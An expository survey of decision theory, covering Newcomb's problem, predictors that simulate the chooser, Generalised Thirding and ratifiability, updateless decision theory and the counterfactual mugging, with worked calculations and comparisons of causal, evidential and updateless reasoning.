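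Price then adds the option of not betting, so the tip gives only the probability of tails *if* you bet. Lewis insisted that causal decision theory must use unconditional probabilities, because probabilities conditional on the act would turn it back into evidential decision theory. Price thinks the only unconditional probability available is 1/2, which favors betting on heads. So Lewis must give up his view of foreknowledge or his decision theory, or say that the best bet depends on whether you are allowed to turn down free money.

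A causal reasoner may have a way out. If you think you will bet with probability *b*, and the coin is fair when you don't, your unconditional credence in heads is 0.5 − 0.49b. Tails is the better bet once this credence falls below 1/3, when *b* exceeds about 0.34 (own arithmetic). Since betting costs nothing, you should expect to bet. Price could object that people can't forecast a choice while making it, since he holds that deliberation crowds out prediction.

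This escape isn't available in another of Price's cases, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The tip is that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. If the two acts are equally likely, the joint measure is the same as in the first table. Price concludes that anyone who lets foreknowledge override chance should one-box here, and in Newcomb's problem too.

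Price proposes defining causal dependence by the conditional probabilities an expert evidential reasoner would use. One-boxing then counts as making a full box more likely, so causal and evidential reasoners agree. Price expects this to look like a verbal trick at first. The definition doesn't help with the transparent problem, because once you have seen the million, neither act changes the probability that it is there.

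Gallow mentions some less drastic responses, including theories by Hitchcock and by Stern that depart from standard causal decision theory only when there is foreknowledge, and an argument by Spencer that some kinds of foreknowledge are impossible. Gallow thinks that foreknowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory, and that the apparent problems are not problems at all, are old problems in a new form, or are about what would have happened if you had acted differently.

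Nikk Effingham argues that when time travel is involved, causal reasoners should often do what evidential reasoners do. In an example that Bourne and Caddick Bourne take from his 2020 book, a newspaper from the future reports that a person with one thumb will find a statue that you want more than your thumb. Everyone else seems to have two thumbs, and Effingham thinks you should cut one of yours off with the hedge clippers you have. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that losing a thumb doesn't help you find a statue unless you also hold fixed that nobody else will have one thumb. But then the report already implies that you will find the statue, so you could just as well be pleased about that and wonder how you will lose the thumb.

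The foreknowledge case closest to the full box comes from a letter Lewis wrote in 1982. A knight can spend everything he has on armour before a battle. In Effingham's version, he has a 99% chance of surviving with the armour and a 50% chance without it. A reliable crystal ball shows that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had no idea whether the knight should buy it, and that there were excellent reasons both ways.

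If we delete the possibilities in which the knight dies, he is certain to survive with or without armour, so buying it wastes money. Bourne and Caddick Bourne observe that the money he saves by going without is like the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, which makes going without armour resemble two-boxing. It also resembles two-boxing in doing worse as a policy. A knight who treats the outcome as settled whatever the crystal ball shows, and so never buys armour, has a 50% chance of surviving each battle, compared with 99% for a knight who always buys it.

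## What if you might be the predictor's simulation?

If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of you, Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the case with the rooms. The copy's choice determines what Omega puts in the opaque box, and the real you faces the boxes afterwards. Both have the same experiences, so neither can tell which one they are.

Neal argues for one-boxing on the grounds that you might be the predictor's simulation. Almost any memory might affect how someone chooses in Newcomb's problem, so a predictor that is hardly ever wrong would have to measure the person's brain in detail and simulate it. If you accept functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation is another conscious being, and you can't know that you aren't that being. Neal notes that Scott Aaronson published the same idea in a 2005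 blog post.

The argument needs only ordinary causal reasoning. If you are the simulation, Omega hasn't yet filled the opaque box, and taking one box will cause it to put $1,000,000 there. If you are real, the contents are settled, and taking one box costs you $1,000. Cooper and colleagues give each possibility a credence of 1/2, which makes one-boxing better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

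Thirders and halfers agree on the even odds because Omega always runs the simulation, so every possible world contains both the real you and the simulated one. The argument would also work with a much lower credence, since one-boxing is better whenever the probability that you are simulated is above 1 in 1,001 (own arithmetic).

A simulation won't be around to spend the money. Neal therefore supposes that the simulated you has sympathy for the real you, or that you intended to give the money to a good cause anyway. If you care only about what you will receive, one-boxing gains you nothing as a simulation and loses you $1,000 as a real person, so you should take both boxes. The discussion below assumes that you care about what the real person gets, whichever of the two you are.

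Neal also answers Nozick's argument for two-boxing, which is that a friend who could see into both boxes would tell you to take both. Neal replies that if you are simulated, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation would recommend taking one box. But the claim about what the friend would recommend seems right only if the friend might be simulated too. A friend who knew that the boxes were real would know that you were real, and would still recommend taking both.

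### A predictor that simulates you only on tails

Cooper and colleagues also model a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. There is one of you on heads and two on tails, so the weights are those of H1, T1 and T2. Let M be the amount Omega may put in the opaque box and k the amount in the other box.

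| Where you might be | Thirding | Halfing | Causal gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and the coin fell heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | −k |
| Real, and the coin fell tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −k |
| Simulated, and the coin fell tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | M |

One-boxing gains a causal reasoner (M − 2k)/3 on average if they are a thirder and (M − 3k)/4 if they are a halfer, so it is better when M/k is above 2 for the thirder and above 3 for the halfer. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth 3M/4 and two-boxing is worth M/4 + k, so one-boxing is better when M/k is above 2. The thirder's threshold is therefore the right one (own arithmetic). Evidential reasoners have different thresholds, because each copy's choice is also evidence about what the other will do.

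With the usual M of $1,000,000 and k of $1,000, thirders and halfers both one-box. They disagree when M is $2,500 and k is $1,000. The thirder then expects to gain about $167 by one-boxing, while the halfer expects to lose $125. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625, so the halfer's choice costs $250 on average (own arithmetic).

In causal reasoning, you evaluate one copy's choice at a time, while a policy covers both copies. To find the policy's value by adding up the effects of single choices, you have to weight each choice by the full probability of its world. The thirder does this with weights of 1/2 each before rescaling, so the total gain is M/2 − k/2 − k/2, which equals the ex ante difference. The halfer's weights halve the benefit from the simulation's choice, to M/4, but reduce the cost only from k to 3k/4, because the real person on heads keeps their full weight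 of 1/2.

Unlike the thirder's threshold, the halfer's depends on why Omega makes mistakes as well as how often. Suppose Omega simulates you every time, but a careless assistant reverses the result in one case out of four. (Neal uses such an assistant to explain how Omega could make errors unrelated to the person.) Omega is still right 75% of the time, and the ex ante values are the same. But now halfers, like thirders, give even odds to being simulated. A simulation that takes one box raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4, so the average gain from one-boxing is M/4 − k/2, and both thirders and halfers one-box when M/k is above 2 (own arithmetic).

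More generally, suppose that Omega simulates you with probability *t* and otherwise fills the box at random. A thirder one-boxes if M/k is above 1/t, and a halfer if it is above 2/t − 1. These thresholds are equal if Omega always simulates you, but the halfer's is almost twice as high if Omega rarely does. With the usual payoffs, a thirder one-boxes if Omega's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is also the threshold for evidential reasoning without copies. A halfer needs an accuracy of about 50.1% (own arithmetic).

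### What Omega can tell someone who may be simulated

Suppose Omega announces the coin toss result to everyone, including the simulation, and you hear "tails". This deletes the possibility that you are the real person on heads. Thirders and halfers now agree that they are simulated with probability 1/2, and both one-box if M is greater than k. If you hear "heads", you know that you are real and that Omega filled the box at random, so you take both boxes.

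Together, these responses are worth 3M/4 + k/2 ex ante. With M at $2,500 and k at $1,000, they are worth $2,375, compared with $1,875 for one-boxing without an announcement (own arithmetic). Deletion leads both thirders and halfers to the best policy here, because the simulation hears what the real person would hear.

The message "You are the real one" deletes the possibility that you are the simulation. Thirders and halfers disagree about the relative weight of the two real people who remain, but this doesn't affect the decision, because neither real person can change what is in the box. A causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes.

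If Omega tells only the real person that they are real, the simulation never hears this, so its choice doesn't predict how you respond to hearing it. You could one-box if you hear nothing, since silence means that you are simulated, and two-box if Omega tells you that you are real. This policy is worth 3M/4 + k, or $2,875 in the example (own arithmetic). Omega no longer predicts your choice well, because on tails it always expects you to one-box and you always take both boxes.

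If Omega predicts by simulating your response to "you are the real one", then the simulation hears the message too, and Omega has told it something false. You and the simulation were both certain to hear the same words, so they are no evidence about which one you are, and the weights should stay as they were. Assuming that Omega lies only to simulations doesn't help, because you would have to know you were real before you could rely on its honesty.

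### Seeing a full box

Transparent boxes raise the same difficulty. To find out by simulation what you would do on seeing a full box, Omega has to show one to a simulated you. Suppose it does this once, fills the real box if the simulation takes one box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Seeing a full box then no longer proves that the money is there, because you may be the simulation.

Let *p* be the probability that you take one box when you see a full one, and suppose the simulated and real you randomize independently. The simulation always sees a full box. The real you sees one only if the simulation took one box, which has probability *p*. The weights are therefore 1 for being simulated and *p* for being real, so your credence that you are simulated is 1/(1 + *p*). Halfers who count both copies in every world get the same ratio (own arithmetic).

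This measure depends on your own policy. If you are certain to take one box, you should think you are equally likely to be simulated or real. If you are certain to take both boxes, you should conclude that you are the simulation, because the real you would never see a full box. But then you have an excellent reason to take one box.

To find the causal gain from one-boxing, take the two cases separately:

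- If you are simulated and take one box, the real you will see a full box and get M, plus k with probability 1 − p. If you take both, the real you will see an empty box and get k. The gain is M + (1 − p)k − k = M − pk.
- If you are real, taking one box costs you k.

With weights of 1 and *p*, the total is (M − pk) − pk, or

M − 2pk.

Dividing by 1 + p gives the expected gain but doesn't change its sign. Ex ante, the real you sees a full box with probability *p* and an empty one with probability 1 − p, so the policy is worth

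p(M + (1 − p)k) + (1 − p)k = pM − p²k + k.

The derivative of this with respect to *p* is M − 2pk. A causal reasoner with these weights therefore favors one-boxing exactly when slightly raising *p* would improve the policy (own arithmetic).

With the usual payoffs, M − 2pk is at least $998,000 whatever *p* is, so the causal reasoner takes one box while looking at the million. When Omega ran no copy of you, both causal and evidential reasoners took both boxes after seeing the million, because deletion left only possibilities in which the box was full. Here the causal reasoner still deletes everything the observation excludes, but seeing a full box doesn't exclude being simulated.

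The dependence on *p* is easier to see if M and k are both $1,000 (own arithmetic).

| Probability of taking one box | Credence that you are simulated | Expected causal gain from one-boxing | Ex ante value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | $400 | $1,187.50 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $0 | $1,250 |
| 3/4 | 4/7 | −$286 | $1,187.50 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −$500 | $1,000 |

Neither definite choice is stable, because expecting to take both boxes gives you a reason to take only one, and vice versa. At *p* = 1/2 you are indifferent, so you have no reason to change, and this is also the best policy. Randomizing helps because it gives a 1/4 chance that the simulation takes one box and the real you takes both.

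### Generalised Thirding

Weights of 1 and *p* also appear in a puzzle about a forgetful driver. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man driving home on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

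If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when *p* = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein require his beliefs about which exit he is at to match the long-run proportion of his visits to each exit. Over 300 trips with the best policy, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so he should be 60% confident that he is at the first.

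Suppose he reconsiders at an exit, treating his policy at the other one as fixed. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an expected value of 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit, given his policy at the second, and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also 1.6 (own arithmetic). He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan, though he would have one if he thought of himself as choosing for both exits at once.

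Cooper and colleagues call this way of forming beliefs *Generalised Thirding*. Your credence that you are in a situation *s*, given that you follow a policy π, is

(expected number of times *s* occurs under π) / (expected number of times you have to act under π).

In the case with the rooms, this gives the thirder's credence of 1/3 for each copy. With transparent boxes, the expected numbers are 1 and *p*.

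A policy is *ratifiable* if no act would be better now than the one it prescribes, assuming that you follow the policy at every other point. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses Generalised Thirding whenever all the dependence between choices comes from exact copies or repeated occasions.

The proof works by changing the policy slightly. Suppose you become more likely, by ε, to choose some act whenever you face the decision. The chance that this alters your choice on two occasions is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small, so the change in the policy's value is ε times a sum over situations. Each term is the expected number of times the situation occurs multiplied by what you would gain by doing the act there once and changing nothing else. The expected numbers are the thirder's weights before rescaling, so the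 sum is the causal gain from the act. If the policy is the best one, no small change can improve it, so no act can have a positive causal gain.

### Predictors that run no simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this result also holds for a predictor that never runs you. They call anything whose behavior varies with your policy a *dependant*. Its *dependence function* describes how the behavior varies, without specifying the cause. For example, if you one-box with probability *p*, the predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the box with probability 1/4 + p/2.

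Some dependence functions behave as if the dependant ran a fixed number of simulations and then followed a rule. Cooper and colleagues show that a function does this exactly when it is a polynomial in the probabilities of your acts that can be written with no negative coefficients. The function 1/4 + p/2 qualifies because it equals 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which describes one simulation with a careless assistant. A function with a square root doesn't qualify, but with enough simulations you can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. As the approximation improves, the best policies in the approximate problems approach those in the original problem.

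Their most general method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, doesn't model any simulations and requires only that the dependence function be differentiable. When you shift your policy slightly towards some act, the dependant's behavior shifts ρ times as fast towards some behavior τ. Your credence that you are the dependant is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times it acts. You also assume that if you are the dependant and choose the act, the dependant will do τ.

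The main theorem is that a policy is ratifiable with these beliefs if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value to first order. So every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, provided that policies are still judged evidentially.

Many values of ρ satisfy the definition. For the predictor that is right 75% of the time and a policy of always one-boxing, any ρ of at least 2/3 works (own arithmetic).

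| ρ | Credence that you are the prediction | Chance of a full box if, as the prediction, you take one box | Chance if you take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/5 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 3/4 | 7/10 |

All three rows favor one-boxing when M/k is above 2. As you become more confident that you are the prediction, you think your choice has less influence on the box, and the two changes cancel. This makes it hard to interpret the credences as beliefs about where you are, since no evidence could favor 2/5 over 10/11. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that would justify good policies. The theorem shows that such beliefs exist, but it doesn't give an independent reason to hold them.

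### Where the theorem fails

The theorem can fail if the dependence function is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such a function, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. To count as reasonable, a theory must give some credence to being any exact copy of you that might exist, treat your choice as making that copy more likely to choose the same way, and give no credence to situations that could never arise under your policy.

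A small example, constructed here, shows how this can happen. Suppose Omega twice measures the exact probability with which you would take one box. A measurement is positive if the probability is at least 1/2, and Omega fills the box if either measurement is positive. If M is greater than k, the best policy is to one-box with probability exactly 1/2, which guarantees M and also gets you k half the time. Under this policy both measurements are positive, so changing one would still leave the box full. If you imagine that you are one of the measurements, your choice therefore makes no difference, but if you are the real person, you gain k by taking both boxes. Any nonzero credence in being the real person then favors two-boxing, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

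The theorem also assumes that you and your dependants can randomize independently. In another of their examples, you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. Omega simulates you and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it declines. If you and the simulation toss separate coins, picking a box at random makes an average profit of 50 cents. If your coins always match, you never get the $3, so the best policy is to decline. But declining isn't ratifiable, because if you expect the simulation to decline, each box has an even chance of containing $3, and as the real person you would rather pay for one.

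### Bad policies that are also ratifiable

Even when the best policy is ratifiable, worse ones may be too. Suppose that Omega runs two simulations and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if both take one box. There are three of you, so you give probability 2/3 to being simulated. If you one-box with probability *p*, the causal gain from one-boxing is

(2/3) × p × $1,000,000 − (1/3) × $1,000.

If *p* is 1, this is strongly positive, so always one-boxing is ratifiable. If *p* is 0, it is negative, because each simulation expects the other to take both boxes, and so taking one box wouldn't get that box filled. Always two-boxing is therefore also ratifiable, and it gets you $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 (own arithmetic). The reasoning is right about the effects of a single choice, but changing a single choice can't get you from always two-boxing to always one-boxing.

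*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which policies pass the test. For causal reasoning with Generalised Thirding, the ratifiable policies are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the ex ante value, where no small permitted change to the policy improves that value to first order. These include the best policy, but also policies that are only locally best and sometimes ones that are locally worst. You can search for a ratifiable policy by repeatedly making small improvements, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The paper studies such problems partly because another agent might simulate an AI agent in advance to check that it can be trusted.

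Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the worst possible policy is ratifiable. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one of them defects, Dorothea gets 5 if she is the defector and 0 if she isn't. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

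1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority with probability 5/6, doing the opposite otherwise. Generalised Thirding therefore gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable, and their values, which are this report's own calculations, show that ratifiability guarantees little.

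| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy and 0.36 is the worst. At 0.36, Dorothea is indifferent between her acts, so causal reasoning gives her no reason to change. If she became slightly more likely to cooperate, cooperating would start to look better, and she could improve from there.

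### When the prediction isn't a conscious copy

The argument so far rests on the idea that you might be the simulation, but Omega may be able to predict you without creating anyone. Neal replies that people who want us to take Newcomb's problem seriously as a paradox should at least suggest how such accurate predictions would be possible without simulation or backward causation. That is a fair request if Omega is almost perfect. But an Omega that is right 75% of the time could work from statistics about groups of people, and even a very accurate one might model only the parts of your thinking that affect this choice. If whatever Omega runs isn't conscious, you can infer from being conscious that you aren't it, so you delete that possibility and take both boxes.

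Suppose that Omega always simulates you accurately, but you are unsure whether the simulation is conscious and give that probability *c*. A thirder's weights are then *c* for being simulated and 1 for being real, so a causal reasoner one-boxes when *cM* is greater than *k*. With the usual payoffs, a *c* of just over one in a thousand is enough. With *M* = $2,500 and *k* = $1,000, *c* has to be above 0.4 (own arithmetic). With these payoffs, a causal reasoner who sets *c* at 0.3 will take both boxes and get $1,000, when one-boxing would have paid $2,500. The ex ante comparison doesn't depend on *c*, because one-boxing gets you *M* and two-boxing gets you *k* whether or not the simulation is conscious.

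Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with the prediction even if Omega doesn't literally simulate you. They reason that whether you might be something could depend only on how it behaves or functions, so if the prediction is certain to match your choice, you could treat it as an exact copy of you. This seems a much stronger claim than functionalism, which says that anything that works in the same way as your mind has a mind like yours. A correct prediction might have nothing in common with your mind except its answer. For example, a note reading "one box" could match your choice perfectly, but that would give you no reason to think you might be the note.

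The suggestion does solve a problem for the causal reasoner. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins who reason alike, so their choices in a prisoner's dilemma tend to match, but who wear shoes of different colors. One twin sees that her shoes are blue and knows that the other's are red. If she deletes the possibility that she is the other twin, causal reasoning leads her to defect, although the color of her shoes has no effect on how closely the choices match. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't require her to give credence only to situations in which she would see what she sees. Causal reasoning can then support the ex ante optimal policy again, but she has to give weight to being someone who is looking at red shoes, even though she can see that hers are blue.

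## Should the measure be updated at all?

The twin in blue shoes can reach the best policy by causal reasoning only if she gives weight to a situation she knows she isn't in. A more direct response is to leave the prior measure unchanged and take the act that the best policy prescribes for what she sees.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the best-known test of this response. Omega, who is honest, tells you that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of the offer before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov adds that the coin landed tails in almost all branches of a many-worlds universe, so you can't count on a real counterpart getting the $10,000 in another branch.

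| | Heads (weight 1/2) | Tails (weight 1/2) | Value by the prior | Value after deleting heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once you delete heads, paying only loses you money. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential reasoners both refuse. With no weight on heads, your payment can neither cause anything there nor be good news about it. Judged by the prior, the policy of paying is much better, even if Omega isn't a good predictor. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, paying is better at any accuracy above 50.5% (own arithmetic).

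If you had known about the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 for refusing, which would have made it cheaper to pay. Nesov asks whether you should pay without the contract.

The offer to the copies in the rooms has the same structure: they pay $100 on heads, and each copy receives $10,000 on tails. Paying is worth $9,950 under the thirder's original weights and $4,950 under the halfer's, but after deleting possibilities, both expect to lose $100 (own arithmetic).

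### Choosing the policy before the message

You should pay according to *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. Possible worlds are programs, some of which run S. To choose an output for X, the agent works out how all the programs would run for each output S might return.

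Some programs never run S on X and don't otherwise depend on what S would return. The agent can ignore these programs, but Dai says there is "no need to set the probabilities of those programs to 0 and renormalize". In the heads program of the counterfactual mugging, the predictor never asks S for money but does predict what S would do if asked, so the agent has to take that program into account.

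McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later version in which the agent evaluates whole policies. Before receiving any input, it calculates the expected utility of every rule *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)U(E).

The sum runs over the possible histories E. U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is its weight if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the best rule, f\*, and on receiving X it returns f\*(X). Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* gives a version of the same idea for copies who decide together.

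In most situations this gives the same acts as updating. Let w(x) be the prior weight of possibility x and π(m | x) the probability of hearing message m there. Suppose that what you get in x depends only on how you respond to the message you actually hear in x. A policy *f* is then worth

Σₘ Σₓ w(x)π(m | x)U(x, f(m)).

Each message has its own inner sum, so you can choose each response separately. The weights in that sum, w(x)π(m | x), are the ones Bayes' rule gives before rescaling. The best policy is therefore to update on whatever you hear and act on the result (own derivation). The best policy can differ from updating only if your payoff in some possibility depends on how you would have responded to a message you don't hear there, as in the counterfactual mugging, where your payoff on heads depends on your response to "tails".

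Dai illustrates the ordinary case with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent states the probability that it will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. After one red ball is drawn, this is 4/9, the same probability that updating would give.

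This also answers an objection in MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a close relative of UDT in which you consider what would follow if your decision algorithm had a different output. MacAskill imagines that you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. Judged by the prior, avocado still looks better, which is absurd. Abram Demski replies in the discussion that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like, which here is hummus.

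### What the remaining weight means

If you know that the coin landed tails, your weight of 1/2 on heads can't mean that you are still half confident of heads. If someone offered you a bet on the coin after you heard "tails", you would put everything on tails even as an updateless reasoner, because you would be placing that bet only in the tails world.

A more natural reading is that the weight measures how much the agent cares about each world. Dai's agent starts with preferences about how a whole collection of programs should run. Dai notes that if what it wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent those preferences. The probabilities are then part of a description of what the agent wants. When the agent learns that the coin fell tails, it learns where it is, but it has no obvious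 reason to want something different for the heads world.

On this reading, some disputes about anthropic belief become disputes about ethics. In Bostrom's example of the *presumptuous philosopher*, physicists have two equally plausible theories, and the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. A thirder concludes that the second is about a trillion times more likely and tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them. Suppose the experiment costs a dollar, and skipping it will kill someone if the first theory is true. An updateless reasoner leaves the theories at even odds but notices that the same decision occurs a trillion times as often if the second is true. The reasoner then faces a hard ethical question, which is whether saving a trillion people a dollar each is worth one death.

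### Updating as indifference

Someone who updates can also describe what they do in terms of concern. Let e(x) be 1 if you exist as a conscious observer in possibility x, in the situation where you have to choose, and 0 if you don't. After deletion and rescaling, the expected value of act *a* is

Σ w(x)e(x)U(x, a) / Σ w(x)e(x).

If your choice can't affect whether you exist, the denominator is the same for every act, and you can drop it. This leaves an expectation under the original measure, with a value of zero for every world in which you don't exist. Updating therefore leads to the same choices as keeping the original measure and being indifferent to what happens in those worlds.

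That is a strange preference. If you are absent from a world, you have an obvious reason to stop expecting to be there, but it is less clear why you should also stop caring about everyone in it.

The indifference has odder results when your choice does affect whether you are there to make it. Suppose Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button whose only effect is to hurt you badly if you press it. Omega says it gives people the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that they would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that they wouldn't. The two fates had equal prior probability, and Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time.

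| Your policy | Weight on having the button and humanity flourishing | Weight on having the button and humanity extinct | Credence that humanity flourished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.495 | 0.005 | 99% |
| Don't press | 0.005 | 0.495 | 1% |

If you judge each policy by the measure that updating gives you under that policy, you should press, because you will then be almost certain that humanity has flourished. But by the prior, humanity flourishes with probability 1/2 whatever you do, so a policy of pressing saves no one and gives you a 1/2 chance of being hurt. Rewriting the update as indifference doesn't fix this, because you have the button with a total weight of 1/2 under either policy, so the denominators are equal and pressing still looks better.

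This is a good objection to combining updating with evidential reasoning about your own policy, but not to deletion in general. A causal reasoner who has the button holds their credence in humanity's survival fixed while comparing the two acts, and so doesn't press it.

Treating updating as indifference has another difficulty. Adding 1,000 to the utility of every outcome should never change a decision, because only differences between utilities matter. But suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button, and you count the world without you as zero. You will want to press if the world with you has a utility above zero, so adding a constant can reverse your choice. To avoid this, you would have to say how good or bad it is for you not to exist, which ordinary updating never required.

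### Keeping part of the weight

You could also reduce your concern for the excluded worlds without giving it up altogether. Suppose you multiply their weights by a factor *r* between 0 and 1. Deletion sets *r* to 0, and updateless reasoning sets it to 1. In the counterfactual mugging, you pay if

r × 1/2 × $10,000 > 1/2 × $100,

so *r* only has to be above 0.01. If the reward on heads is $101, it has to be above about 0.99 (own arithmetic). Someone who cares half as much about a world once they know it isn't actual will pay in Nesov's version and refuse in the $101 version. This may be close to how many people would react, although it is hard to tell how much of the reaction comes from the size of the reward.

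The compromise has a drawback at intermediate stakes. If Omega asks for C and would have given you G, paying is worthwhile under the prior whenever G is above C, but you will pay only if G is above C/r. When G is between C and C/r, you want your later self to pay but can predict that it won't. If C is $100, G is $101 and r is 0.9, the policy of paying is worth 50 cents before the toss, so you should be willing to spend up to 50 cents on a contract that forces you to follow it (own arithmetic). This problem arises at some stakes for any r below 1.

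The discount could also apply to only some of what you value. Perhaps you discount benefits to yourself in worlds you have learned are not actual, but not benefits to other people. You would then pay if the $10,000 would have gone to famine relief, but not if it would have gone to you. This fits the ordinary idea of selfishness fairly well, since a selfish person wants money for themselves and not for someone they would have been.

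### Forgetting what you saw

Another way to give weight to excluded possibilities is to forget the observation that excluded them. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) develops this idea for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor that fills the box only for people who would one-box on seeing it full. A two-boxer could never see the box full, so if you do, one-boxing is the only act consistent with the description and there is no decision left to analyse.

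Leong recovers a decision by erasing the fact that the box is full, which leaves two consistent stories. In one, you see a full box, take only that box and get $1,000,000. In the other, you see an empty box, take both and get $1,000. The first is better, so one-boxing is the right choice. The comparison also requires you to change whose outcome you care about, from the person who sees a full box to the person who leaves the room, whatever they saw.

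Deciding how much to erase takes care. In one of Leong's examples, you later make a second choice, between $1,000 and $2,000 if you one-boxed, or between nothing and $10 million if you two-boxed. If you forget everything about how you make decisions, "one-boxing" no longer has a definite value, since some one-boxers would choose badly the second time. Leong's remedy is to evaluate a single policy that covers all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million (own arithmetic).

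Leong had doubts about erasure before the end of the year. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* calls it misleading, because people who discuss the problem don't really forget that the box is full. They replace "you see a full box" with "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one", and treat the result as the same problem. Leong thinks that mathematics can't show which assumption to relax, and that social convention determines what counts as the same problem. He also rejects Neal's suggestion that you might be the simulation, because a predictor has to reproduce only the parts of your mind that make the decision.

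A commenter wrote a short program in which the predictor calls the agent on a simulated full box and two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong replied that the program might be correct, but someone still had to justify it as a translation of "you see a full box". That seems right, and it also limits how much erasure can help with the counterfactual mugging. In that problem, paying and refusing are both consistent with everything Omega told you, so you don't need to forget anything to have a decision to make. If you choose to forget that the coin fell tails, paying is the better choice, but you would need some other reason to forget it.

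### Paying when you know you will gain nothing

The most obvious objection to updateless reasoning is that it tells you to do things you know will make you worse off. MacAskill's version of this objection is that anyone who pays Omega violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that if you are certain what each act will get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most.

MacAskill illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb. You have to take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who simulated you long ago, and who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying so. Judged by the prior, which ignores the fact that you can see the bomb, the policy of taking Left is better, because someone with that policy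 saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb. This holds unless you would rather lose 10²⁶ dollars than burn to death (own arithmetic).

Demski replies that anyone who states a decision problem should also specify how people come to face it. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, so it covers people who never find a bomb as well as the very rare person who does, and a fair assessment of a policy includes all of them. This shows that Left is the best policy by the prior, but not why the unlucky person facing the bomb should follow it, which was MacAskill's question. Someone who interprets the weights as degrees of concern could say that this person should care enough about the others to burn for them, but few people would find that attractive when the others save only $100 each.

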